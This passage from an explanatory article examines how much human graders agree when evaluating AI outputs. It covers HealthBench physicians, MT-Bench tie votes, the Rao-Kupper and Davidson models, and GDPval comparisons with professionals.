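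Kappa also depends on how often answers pass. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians graded each of 911 items and agreed on 75.6%, slightly less than the 78% in HealthBench, but kappa was higher, at 0.51. The reported figures imply that the Japanese physicians would have agreed on 50% of items by chance, compared with 65% in HealthBench, where most grades are passes. *JHealthBench-L* also measured how much disagreements over single criteria affect the score of a whole answer. Across 78 conversations, the two physicians' scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where 1 is full marks.

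### Specialties, outliers and strictness about particular criteria

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that grading within one's own specialty, such as an eye specialist grading an answer about glaucoma, affected disagreement, but their test was weak. They didn't know the physicians' specialties, so they used a language model to sort the questions into 26 fields and assumed that each physician specialised in the field they graded most often. On average, that field made up only 42% of a physician's grading. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that they could have missed a real effect.

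Disagreement varied somewhat by medical field. Physicians split on 20.8% of family medicine items, 24.1% of emergency medicine items and 25.0% of ophthalmology items. The variation across all fields was statistically significant, but none of the 300 pairwise comparisons between fields was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether a few unusual physicians were causing many of the splits. They removed the grades of seven physicians whose grading was unusually variable, and the overall rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Seven physicians with average workloads would have graded about 8% of the items. If those items had split 10 points more often than the rest, removing the seven should have lowered the rate by about 0.8 points. So these seven were not a major source of disagreement, though the test can't detect subtler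 differences among the other 179.

Physicians may also differ in how strict they are about particular criteria. A physician with an ordinary overall pass rate might be strict about emergency referrals, for example, and relaxed about how a model expresses doubt. Correcting for each physician's average severity would miss this. Borgohain and Mariathas mention among the study's limitations that adding a term for each combination of physician and criterion halved the criterion's share of the variance and left the remainder unchanged. If the missing half went to the new term, strictness about particular criteria would account for about 8% of the variance, three times as much as general severity, and its standard deviation would be about 12 percentage points. The remainder would also divide differently, into about 30 points of real differences and 52 of disagreement.

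In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists practise together for 90 minutes, then rate 360 AI answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. On "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", psychiatrist A's average rating was 3.8 and psychiatrist C's was 2.1. C gave 332 of the answers a 2. In an interview, C explained that a high rating required the answer to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

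The psychiatrists had the same written instructions but applied different rules. A yes-or-no criterion stating which rule to use might have removed most of the gap. A and C were 1.2 points apart on empathy and between 0.4 and 0.7 points apart on each of six other qualities. Across all eight qualities, A averaged 4.19 and C averaged 3.64. Jafari and colleagues chose the three psychiatrists for their different backgrounds, so these gaps may be larger than those between typical psychiatrists.

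The wording of HealthBench's criteria also seems to affect how much physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment). Physicians disagreed more on criteria that more of the models classified as normative, but the effect was small. The classification is also not very reliable, since the three models agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.43).

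The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. As with severity, the effect is larger than these percentages suggest. One estimate, 3.9%, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in the disagreement rate across criteria, so physicians would disagree about 15% of the time on some criteria and about 30% on others.

### Borderline answers

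Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality, measured by the share of grades that were passes. The physicians split on 1.9% of items where more than 94% of grades were passes, and on 38.5% of items where fewer than half were.

Some of this pattern is inevitable, because a middling pass rate requires some passes and some fails. Two physicians who each have a 50% chance of passing an answer will disagree half the time, but only 9.5% of the time if the chance is 95%. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore recalculated the quality measure for each item without using that item's own grades. The pattern remained but was weaker, explaining about 3% of the variation in disagreement. They caution that some circularity may persist.

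The evidence that physicians agree about bad answers is weaker than for good ones, because the lowest quality band includes every answer with a pass rate below 50% and so mixes clearly bad answers with doubtful ones.

*ClinConsensus* (2026) compared grades from two groups of physicians, 135 in all, who applied detailed criteria to AI answers in Chinese. The answers that were harder to grade were often plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, which medicines to avoid or how to follow up. Physicians may disagree about whether such advice needs to be spelled out.

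A yes-or-no grade doesn't show how close a physician thought the answer was to passing. A newer study by Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, used a finer scale. Fifteen clinicians graded 250 outputs in four tasks, with three or four clinicians on each task. The outputs were 200 AI-generated texts, images and videos, and 50 Reddit replies from users tagged as physicians. The clinicians rated each output on ten qualities, including accuracy, safety and empathy, by choosing "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". They had no neutral option but could mark a quality as not applicable.

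Two clinicians chose exactly the same response between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, depending on the task. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the two favourable responses and the two unfavourable ones, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%, so much of the disagreement was about how strongly to approve or disapprove of an output. The remaining fifth to two fifths of paired responses differed over whether to approve or disapprove, or whether the quality applied at all. HealthBench's 78% is near the top of the merged-scale range. However, merging responses can never reduce agreement, and some of the matches will be due to chance.

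### Missing context

The clearest pattern in HealthBench concerns the question the patient asked. A separate panel process, in which physicians had to reach a consensus, labelled some conversations by their type of uncertainty. "Reducible" uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, so asking the patient for more information could resolve it. "Irreducible" uncertainty means that medicine itself has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often physicians split on each type:

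| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Items | Share that split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split are 28 to 72 when information is missing and 13.2 to 86.8 when nothing is uncertain. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.13 to 3.06. For genuine medical uncertainty, the odds ratio is 1.01, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

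One plausible explanation is that physicians fill in missing facts differently. If a parent asks about a dose of fever medicine without giving the child's age, one physician may picture a toddler and another a ten-year-old, and they will judge the same answer differently. But when the medical evidence is unsettled, both may know this and can agree on whether the answer conveys the uncertainty.

A second set of labels supports the same conclusion. Among 3,230 items, physicians disagreed on 35.3% of those where the conversation lacked enough context and 25.8% of those where it had enough, an odds ratio of 1.56.

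Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect of missing context modest because the type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement. But the rate of splits more than doubles when context is missing, from 13% to 28%. The share of variance is low because most pairs of physicians agree even at the higher rate, so the type of uncertainty does little to predict whether any one pair will split. The difference in rates is more useful to someone designing a test. If missing context causes the increase, supplying it could prevent about half of the splits on those items.

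Missing context may not have caused the extra disagreement. The comparison doesn't hold the criterion constant, so conversations with missing context may have had criteria that were harder to judge. The result may also apply to only one kind of conversation. Physicians split on 19.2% of the 8,526 items in the table, exactly the rate for HealthBench's hedging theme, which is about how a model expresses uncertainty, so these are probably the same items. Genuine medical uncertainty might still divide physicians on another theme, such as emergency referrals, where the overall rate was 25.8%. A direct test would be to add the missing facts to some of the conversations and have physicians grade the answers again.

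### Opinions and lapses

No physician graded the same HealthBench item twice, so the grades can't show whether a disagreement reflects two lasting opinions or a momentary mistake. Suppose any two physicians disagree on 22% of items. They might each have a firm opinion about every item. Or they might all have the same opinion but record the wrong grade at random 12.6% of the time, in which case exactly one of the two would be wrong on 2 × 0.126 × 0.874, or 22%, of items. If they graded the items again, each physician would change no grades in the first case and about 22% of them in the second.

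If the splits are lapses, the majority view among five or six physicians will usually be the one they all share. Adding physicians won't resolve differences of opinion, but it will give a more precise estimate of how opinion is divided.

Borgohain and Mariathas could hardly predict from the text which items physicians would disagree on. Given one item with disagreement and one without, their best model, which used features such as length and wording, picked the right one 58% of the time. Models using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, did no better than chance. These results would be expected if the disagreements came from lapses, but also if they came from differences of opinion about clinical details the models failed to capture.

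Borgohain and Mariathas base a rough estimate on a study by Jackson and colleagues, in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a diagnosis between benign and cancerous, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency might make up 20% to 40% of the remainder in HealthBench, or 16 to 33 points of the total variance, out of the 50 to 60 that come from disagreement of any kind. But atypia is notoriously difficult to diagnose and most HealthBench items are easier, so the true figure may well be lower.

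## Ties: expert votes on MT-Bench

HealthBench's physicians could only pass or fail an answer, but reviewers who compare two answers can usually call a tie. In a widely known measurement of agreement about chatbots, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that two people gave the same verdict about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them.

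### The voters and the form

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as a chat assistant. All six are now obsolete, but the votes comparing their answers are still useful because more than one person judged many of the same pairs.

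The 58 voters were mostly graduate students, from more than ten universities, who earned $20 for judging 20 questions. Zheng and colleagues considered them experts because they were more skilled than typical crowdworkers. Each voter judged random questions, so they weren't necessarily experts in each subject. For some questions, such as those in maths, the form offered a reference solution.

For each question, a voter saw two anonymous answers and chose the better one or a tie, then did the same for the follow-up. Voters could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident. They were told to use the tie button "sparsely" but were given no number, so each voter had to decide what that meant.

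When a vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the form also showed the voter GPT-4's explanation and required them to say whether it was reasonable. Voters said it was reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. If the published votes include those changes, they overstate how much people agree on their own, since GPT-4 would have pulled different voters towards the same answer.

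### From 63% to 81%

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the chance that two different, randomly chosen voters gave the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The table shows their results and the number of votes used for each.

| Part of the conversation | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| Follow-up | 67% (707) | 82% (474) |

Some of the increase is due to chance. Two people voting at random would agree a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. But kappa calculated from these chance levels still rises from roughly 0.45 to 0.62 for the first answers.

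If each count is a number of paired votes, voters gave the same verdict on about 454 of the 721 first-answer pairs. They named the same winner on about 388 of the 479 pairs in which both named one, so both called a tie on about 66. Of the 267 disagreements, about 91 involved opposite winners. In the other 176, about two-thirds, one voter named a winner and the other called a tie. Leaving out ties removes 242 pairs on which the voters agreed just 27% of the time.

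Those pairs are probably the hardest to judge. The Chatbot Arena votes showed that ties are more common when two models are closely matched, and people are also likely to pick different winners when the answers are close. Zheng and colleagues found signs of this when they tested GPT-4 as a grader against people's votes. Even with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people only about 70% of the time on evenly matched models, but nearly always on badly mismatched ones. The 81% therefore describes people's agreement on pairs different enough for both voters to name a winner, and it would probably be lower for six models of similar quality.

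A comparison between two agreement rates can reverse if one includes ties and the other doesn't. *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, collected 4,270 votes, of which 2,990 named a winner. Its automatic grader picked the same winner in 72.4% of those 2,990 votes, while two people agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person judged. The paper concludes that the grader agrees with a person more often than two people agree with each other. But with ties included, the grader matched at most 52.6% of the votes. If the 59.1% also includes ties, people agreed with each other more often than the grader agreed with them.

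### A threshold for each reviewer

The *Rao-Kupper model*, which dates from 1967, treats a tie as a difference too small for the reviewer to name a winner. Suppose a reviewer's impression of model X's advantage over model Y is *d* on average, with some random variation from one comparison to the next. The reviewer names X if the impression is above a threshold *t*, names Y if it is below −*t*, and otherwise calls a tie. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, the probabilities are

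$$P(\text{X}) = \sigma(d - t), \qquad P(\text{Y}) = \sigma(-d - t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The original model has a single threshold, but an analyst can give each reviewer their own.

In the earlier example of 100 comparisons, reviewer A recorded 50 wins for X, 10 ties and 40 losses, and reviewer B recorded 30, 50 and 20. The inverse of σ is the log-odds, so A's 50% rate of choosing X gives *d* − *t* = ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and A's 40% rate of choosing Y gives −*d* − *t* = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. Solving the two equations gives *d* = 0.20 and *t* = 0.20. For B, the log-odds are −0.85 and −1.39, which give *d* = 0.27 and *t* = 1.12.

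The two reviewers see almost the same advantage for X but have very different thresholds. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of *d* is about 0.19 for each reviewer, so chance could easily explain the difference of 0.07. The standard errors of *t* are 0.06 and 0.14, so chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 0.92.

A and B can have a similar *d* and still disagree about individual answers, because the model uses only each reviewer's totals. They could prefer X on entirely different requests and get the same estimates. The model also has two unknowns and two proportions to match for each reviewer, so it fits the totals perfectly, and the totals can't show that it's wrong.

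Testing whether one threshold explains a reviewer's tie rate on each pair of models would require comparisons between several pairs. Based on the estimates, the predicted tie rate for two equally good models is 10% for A and 51% for B. If a reviewer forced to choose would pick X 88% of the time (*d* = 2), the predicted tie rates would fall to 4% and 25%.

Recent work often allows thresholds to vary, but not by reviewer. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives each pair of models its own tie parameter. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimate one set of cutoffs for people and another for a model grader. When the two cutoffs in a set are equally far from zero, their model is the Rao-Kupper model. Unequal cutoffs allow for a preference for whichever answer comes first. But all the people share one set of cutoffs, so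 the model would give reviewers A and B a compromise between their two thresholds.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) has the same limitation. It turns a model grader's scores into wins and ties by choosing the threshold that best reproduces people's overall tie rate. For A and B together that rate is 30%, which is far from either one's own tie rate.

### Davidson's alternative

Davidson's 1970 model uses weights instead of a threshold. A win for X has weight $e^{d/2}$, a tie has weight ν, and a win for Y has weight $e^{-d/2}$. The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. A reviewer who calls more ties has a larger ν.

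In Davidson's model, the ratio of wins for X to wins for Y is $e^d$, whatever the tie rate. This gives *d* = ln(50/40) = 0.22 for A and ln(30/20) = 0.41 for B, so B appears to see almost twice as large an advantage for X as A does. In the Rao-Kupper model, a high threshold for naming a winner can explain B's ratio instead. It turns weak impressions into ties, and a larger share of the impressions favouring the worse model are weak, so the remaining wins exaggerate the better model's advantage. The standard errors of Davidson's estimates are 0.21 for A and 0.29 for B, so 100 comparisons are too few to show which explanation is right.

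*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines a Davidson-style model of each item with a separate table of probabilities for each reviewer. The table gives the chance that the reviewer records a win, a tie or a loss for each possible underlying verdict. It can describe a reviewer who often turns narrow wins into ties, or one who often picks the wrong winner. The method has to estimate six numbers per reviewer instead of one threshold, so it needs more data.

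Zhang and colleagues tried this on 303 MT-Bench comparisons with exactly two human votes each, keeping a fifth for testing. Predicting one person's vote by copying the other's was correct 65.6% of the time, in line with the 63% and 67% that Zheng and colleagues found. *BayesJudge*, which also used a model grader's verdicts, was correct 71.3% of the time. The test set had only about 122 votes, so the improvement was about seven more correct predictions.

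### How much tie rates vary

Tie rates for individual reviewers are rarely available, but Zhao and colleagues report a range for their 15 experts in Chinese painting. One expert never called a tie, and another called one in 25.7% of comparisons. Each expert made 3,060 comparisons, so the difference isn't due to chance. Some of it may come from the paintings, since each group of five experts judged a different kind.

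The experts who gave more ties also agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. But an expert who names fewer winners also provides less information for ranking the paintings, so their ranking could be further from the consensus even if they judge quality just as well as the others.

Some published tie rates are calculated from scores, so they don't measure people's willingness to call a tie. Zhang and colleagues report rates of 15.9% for three experts and 13.9% for five crowdworkers who rated news summaries. A tie here means that a person's four scores for one summary had the same average as their four scores for another, so the rate depends heavily on the rating scale. Because the raters never chose a tie themselves, the data can't support the paper's suggestion that the crowdworkers called a tie when in doubt.

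### What each way of counting does to the score

An analyst must decide how to handle ties. The table shows X's score under several methods, for the 100 comparisons and for a case where X is much better than Y (*d* = 2). The second case, and the forced choices in both, are predictions from the Rao-Kupper model.

| Treatment of ties | A, 100 pairs | B, 100 pairs | A, X much better | B, X much better |
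|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each as half a win | 55.0% | 55.0% | 87.9% | 83.3% |
| Drop them | 55.6% | 60.0% | 89.6% | 94.3% |
| Count each as one win and one loss | 54.5% | 53.3% | 86.4% | 76.6% |
| Forbid them | 55.1% | 56.7% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

*Counting ties as half* uses every comparison but pulls the score towards 50%, especially for a reviewer with a high threshold. A and B both come out at 55% in the original example, but they would differ by almost five points if X were much better.

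*Dropping ties* instead exaggerates X's advantage, again mostly for B. If Davidson's model is right, though, dropping them doesn't cause this error.

*Splitting ties at random* gives the same average result as counting each tie as half a win, but adds noise. The coin flips alone would give X's score a standard deviation of 1.6 points for A and 3.5 points for B. Counting halves is just as easy, so there is little reason to split ties at random.

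Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, instead turn each tie into two results, one win for each side. This suits software that accepts only wins and losses, but it gives each tie twice the weight of a decided comparison. B's 100 comparisons become 150 results, and X's score is closer to 50% than with half-wins.

*Forbidding ties* changes the reviewer's task as well as the arithmetic. It removes the effect of the threshold for calling a tie, but it also hides how many pairs were close. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot reveal the share of ties. A 60–40 result could come from a reviewer who saw a clear winner in every pair, or from one like B, who saw a winner in only half the pairs and split those 30 to 20. When they simulated forced choices by turning each tie into a random win or loss, their estimate of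 the tie share was still about 10 points too low after 1,000 comparisons.

A low tie rate also produces more outright contradictions. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared people's votes with the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and of a method that scores answers by the facts they contain. GPT-4.1 called ties on only 4.25% of the single-turn questions. It contradicted the person's choice of winner 1,102 times, compared with 817 for the other method, but it also matched the person's choice more often. When both the person and the grader named a winner, GPT-4.1 contradicted the person 32% of the time and the other method 30%, so most of GPT-4.1's extra contradictions came from naming more winners.

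How a study treats ties affects how many votes it seems to need. For closely matched Chatbot Arena models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* estimates that detecting the better one with 90% probability takes 186 votes if ties are dropped, 300 if they count as half, and 385 if they all count against one side. But the 186 includes only decided votes, so dropping ties saves fewer comparisons than these figures suggest. If a fifth of all votes are ties, collecting 186 decided votes takes over 230 comparisons.

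### Equal answers and undecided reviewers

A tie can mean that two answers are equally good, that both are equally bad, or that the reviewer can't decide. MT-Bench's tie button doesn't distinguish between these, although some undecided reviewers may have used the option to skip the question instead.

Models of unequal strength can also tie, since both may answer an easy factual question correctly. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three sets of public votes in which 30–40% of comparisons were ties. Ties were about 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. Ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings made the ratings 1–3% better at predicting later votes. This is consistent with the finding that closely matched models tie more often, since both the models and the question affect how similar two answers are.

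One way to find out what a reviewer's ties mean is to include pairs whose difference is already known. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, two people labeled such pairs. Both called the answers equivalent in 183 of 200 pairs that differed mainly in how the answers displayed sources. When one answer was slightly more specific, both preferred it in only 1 of 100 pairs. When one answer left out or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning, both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100. Their threshold for preferring an answer seems to lie between a little extra detail and a missing step. A reviewer who called ties on the last group would be missing differences that these two people could see.

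The form can also separate the meanings of a tie. The audit in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* had separate options for "equally good" and "equally bad". Adding a third option for "cannot tell" would keep indecision out of both counts. Tie rates also vary with the type of task. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), ties were most common when people only ranked two translations side by side, and least common when they marked the errors in each translation separately.

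Another option is to let reviewers call a tie, then ask which output they would pick if they had to. If the outputs are equal, the picks should split about evenly and often change when the reviewer sees the pair again. If there is a difference but it is below the reviewer's threshold, the picks should favour the better output. The Rao-Kupper model predicts that B's 50 ties would split about 27 to 23 in favour of X, and detecting a difference that small would take many more ties.

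*SAM Audio* (2025) reports that adding a similar tie-breaking question to ratings of audio outputs made reviewers agree more often and widened the average gap between the two outputs' scores by about 0.15 points. Rating both outputs and answering the question took about two minutes per item, twice as long as a comparison alone. A less time-consuming change would be to replace "sparsely" with a description of the smallest difference that should decide a winner, such as an error the user would have to correct.

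## Wins, ties and losses against professionals: GDPval

MT-Bench's voters compared models with each other, so their votes can't show whether any model could do a professional's job. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, compared seven models' work with that of professionals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Agreement between reviewers was 70.8%, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of two reviewers calls a tie.

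GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a professional's deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

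The results come from 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, five for each occupation. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three reviewers from the task's occupation compared each one with the professional's. This gave nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about as many hours as a full-time employee works in a year.

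Reviewers saw the deliverables without labels and explained their choices in writing. They may still have guessed which was the model's, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Comparing two deliverables cancels out a reviewer's harshness only if the reviewer is equally harsh on both. A reviewer who recognises AI-written work and dislikes it will mark down only the model's deliverable, and will keep disagreeing with a colleague who doesn't mind AI-written work.

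### What 70.8% agreement means

A reviewer's grade is 1 for preferring the model's deliverable, 0 for preferring the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. If two reviewers give grades H₁ and H₂, their agreement is

$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

A pair of reviewers scores 1 if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and 0 if they pick opposite winners. Patwardhan and colleagues averaged these scores over every pair of reviewers for each deliverable, then over all the deliverables. They left out 12 of the 220 tasks because OpenAI's automated grader couldn't handle them reliably.

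If there were no ties, three reviewers could either be unanimous, which scores 100%, or split two to one, which scores 33% because only one of the three pairs matches. An average of 70.8% would then mean that reviewers were unanimous on 56% of deliverables and split on the other 44%.

If one voter choosing a tie and another choosing a winner counted as half an agreement, the MT-Bench voters' agreement on first answers would be about 75%, slightly higher than GDPval's. The MT-Bench figure of 63% is lower because it counts those cases as disagreements.

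Reviewers can also score well on this measure by chance. The table shows the expected agreement between two reviewers who choose verdicts at random, for different frequencies of wins, ties and losses.

| Frequencies of the verdicts | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|
| Half for the model, half for the professional, no ties | 50% |
| A third for each verdict | 56% |
| One in eight for the model, the rest for the professional, no ties | 78% |
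| All ties | 100% |

In the second row, the reviewers give the same verdict a third of the time. Four-ninths of the time one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and two-ninths of the time they pick opposite winners. With half credit for a tie against a winner, the score is 1/3 + ½ × 4/9, or 56%. The last row is the biggest problem for the measure, because two reviewers who mark everything a tie without opening the files would get a perfect score.

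Reviewers A and B, from the earlier example of 100 comparisons, gave the same verdict on 51 pairs. On 44 pairs one named a winner and the other called a tie, and on five they named opposite winners. GDPval's measure counts each of the 44 as half an agreement, so their agreement is 51 + 22, or 73%. It would be 53% by chance, given how often each reviewer used each verdict.

### A correction for chance was available

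Patwardhan and colleagues write that kappa and a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, are "less directly applicable" because their grades are ordinal, with a tie between a win and a loss. This is a fair objection to ordinary kappa, but weighted kappa, which dates from 1968, handles ordinal grades.

If a tie against a winner counts as half a disagreement, the observed agreement in weighted kappa is the same number as GDPval's measure. Only the correction for chance is missing. For A and B it gives

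$$\kappa_w = \frac{0.73 - 0.53}{1 - 0.53} = 0.43$$

which is the weighted kappa in the original example.

Krippendorff's alpha may suit GDPval even better, because it works with any number of reviewers and with missing grades. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if all the grades were shuffled, and it has an ordinal form. For A and B, ordinal alpha is 0.55, higher than 0.43 mainly because it squares the distances between grades. When one reviewer grades a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as about a quarter of a full disagreement instead of half. This matters a lot when two reviewers' disagreements are mostly of this kind, so anyone reporting such a statistic should also give its weights.

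GDPval's agreement of 70.8% can be roughly corrected for chance. It corresponds to a weighted kappa of 0.42 if chance agreement is 50%, or 0.34 if it is 56%. HealthBench's physicians were in the same range, with a kappa of about 0.38. There are still good reasons to publish the uncorrected figure, since it is easier to understand and kappa can be misleading when one verdict is very common. But readers need the frequency of wins, ties and losses to interpret either figure.

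### Why agreement falls as models improve

Reviewers agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' deliverables are easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to be preferred. If a promised spreadsheet is missing, as was often the case with Gemini and Grok, reviewers hardly need to weigh one quality against another.

Chance must also explain part of the pattern. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so if there were no ties, two reviewers who each picked it at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39.0%, they would agree 52% of the time. If reviewers were equally consistent about both models, with a kappa of 0.38 for each, their raw agreement would still be about 86% for GPT-4o and 70% for GPT-5.

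Once models overtake professionals, chance agreement rises again, and it is the same for a model that wins 87.5% of comparisons as for one that wins 12.5%. Raw agreement should therefore be lowest when models and professionals are about equal, then rise even if reviewers never become more consistent. Unfortunately, people who follow the benchmark are most interested in the point where the two are equal.

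A model can score near 50% against professionals in very different ways. It might do clearly better than they do on half the tasks and clearly worse on the other half, in which case reviewers would agree on nearly every comparison. Or every comparison might be so close that the verdict depends on who grades it. An employer could use the first model for the tasks it does well, but the second model's results would give little guidance about which tasks to assign it. Reporting the share of deliverables on which all three reviewers agreed would help distinguish the two cases.

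Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that stronger models could eventually replace the professionals as the standard of comparison, so that the benchmark can keep measuring improvement. But if each new model is compared with one of similar strength, agreement could stay near its lowest level indefinitely.

### A second opinion on GPT-5's losses

The paper also describes a separate check in which other experts looked at deliverables for which GPT-5 had lost to the professional, and rated how serious the failure was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In about 29% of ratings, the expert judged the work bad or catastrophic (catastrophic in about 3%). In 23%, the expert rejected the original verdict and said that GPT-5's work was better.

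Correcting GPT-5's score for these mistakes would also require a second opinion on its wins, which nobody reported. Leaving ties aside, GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, and reversing 23% of those losses would raise its win rate from 39% to 53%, enough to beat the professionals. But if the new experts liked GPT-5's work no more than the first reviewers did, they would have reversed as many wins as losses. That would be about 14 of every 100 comparisons in each direction, or 36% of the wins, leaving GPT-5's win rate at 39%.

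Adding the two kinds of reversal gives 28 disagreements per 100 comparisons, so the 23% is consistent with the 70.8% agreement between reviewers, as the paper notes, even though it looks like a lower rate of disagreement.

The form probably affected the answers. It had no option for equally good work, so an expert who saw no difference still had to pick one. The option to reverse the verdict opened with a statement of disagreement with the "original expert grader", so every expert could tell how the first reviewer had voted. Some may have been reluctant to contradict a colleague, so the 23% figure could be too low.

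### One set of grades, several headlines

Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, and reviewers preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4%. If 10% of the comparisons were ties, Claude's win rate was 37.6%, and counting each tie as half a win would raise it to 42.6%.

If there are any ties, a model with a win-or-tie rate of 50% still loses to professionals more often than it wins. With 10% ties, equal quality would give 45% wins, 10% ties and 45% losses, which is a win-or-tie rate of 55%. The more ties there are, the higher the rate that corresponds to equal quality.

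The reviewers' tie thresholds can therefore change the headline by a lot. The model fitted to A's and B's verdicts in the discussion of MT-Bench predicted that, for two equally good outputs, A would call a tie 10% of the time and B 51% of the time. A model exactly as good as a professional would have these rates:

| Reviewer | Win rate | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 55% |
| B | 24.5% | 75.5% |

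By B's grades, the model matches or beats professionals three times out of four, and professionals match or beat the model just as often. A journalist could accurately report either figure alone, but readers would not learn that the model and the professionals are equally good. Replacing A with B would also raise the model's win-or-tie rate by 20 points without any change to the model.

The result also depends on whether one counts tasks or comparisons. Shortly after giving Claude's 47.6%, Patwardhan and colleagues write that models' deliverables matched or outperformed the professionals' in "just over half the tasks". The paper doesn't explain the difference. The first figure may count comparisons and the second tasks. Suppose a model won or tied six of the nine comparisons on each of 52 tasks out of 100, and two or three of the nine on each of the others. It would match or outperform the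 professional on 52% of tasks but win or tie only about 48% of comparisons. The second statement may instead pool the best results of several models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, republishes results from GDPval's public leaderboard. Epoch's chart shows the win rate by default, with the win-or-tie rate available in a menu. The 47.6% in the paper is a win-or-tie rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the default chart.

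### Averages without reviewers

The paper breaks down win rates by sector, occupation, file type and task length, but not by reviewer. The public release contains only prompts and reference files, not individual grades. With three reviewers per deliverable, those grades would be enough to estimate each person's tie threshold, provided the same people graded many tasks together. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the 70.8% reflects scattered disagreements or a few reviewers who rarely prefer a model's work.

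The results by occupation need the most caution. Each model's result for an occupation comes from five tasks and 45 comparisons, all graded by reviewers from that occupation. If nurses prefer a model's work less often than estate agents do, the nursing tasks may be harder for the model, or the nurses may be less willing to choose AI work. We can't tell which, because the two groups of reviewers don't overlap. Comparing models within an occupation is safer, as long as the same people graded all the models.

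Reviewers may also have favoured different models. They considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so reviewers who care about polished slides would tend to favour Claude, and those who check every calculation, GPT-5. If so, Claude's first place depends partly on how many reviewers of each kind took part.

An experiment with GPT-5 suggests that appearance mattered a good deal. Its PDFs often contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its layouts and avoid wordiness. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also told GPT-5 to check for correctness, so better formatting may not account for the whole increase.

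GDPval could also help show whether missing context makes reviewers disagree. HealthBench left that question open, though its physicians disagreed more often about conversations that lacked context. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, on average, by removing details such as where to find data in the reference files, and GPT-5 did worse. If reviewers also disagreed more often about that work, missing context might be the reason, though the change in GPT-5's work could also explain it. The paper reports the change in performance but not how often reviewers disagreed.

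### Newer tests of professional work

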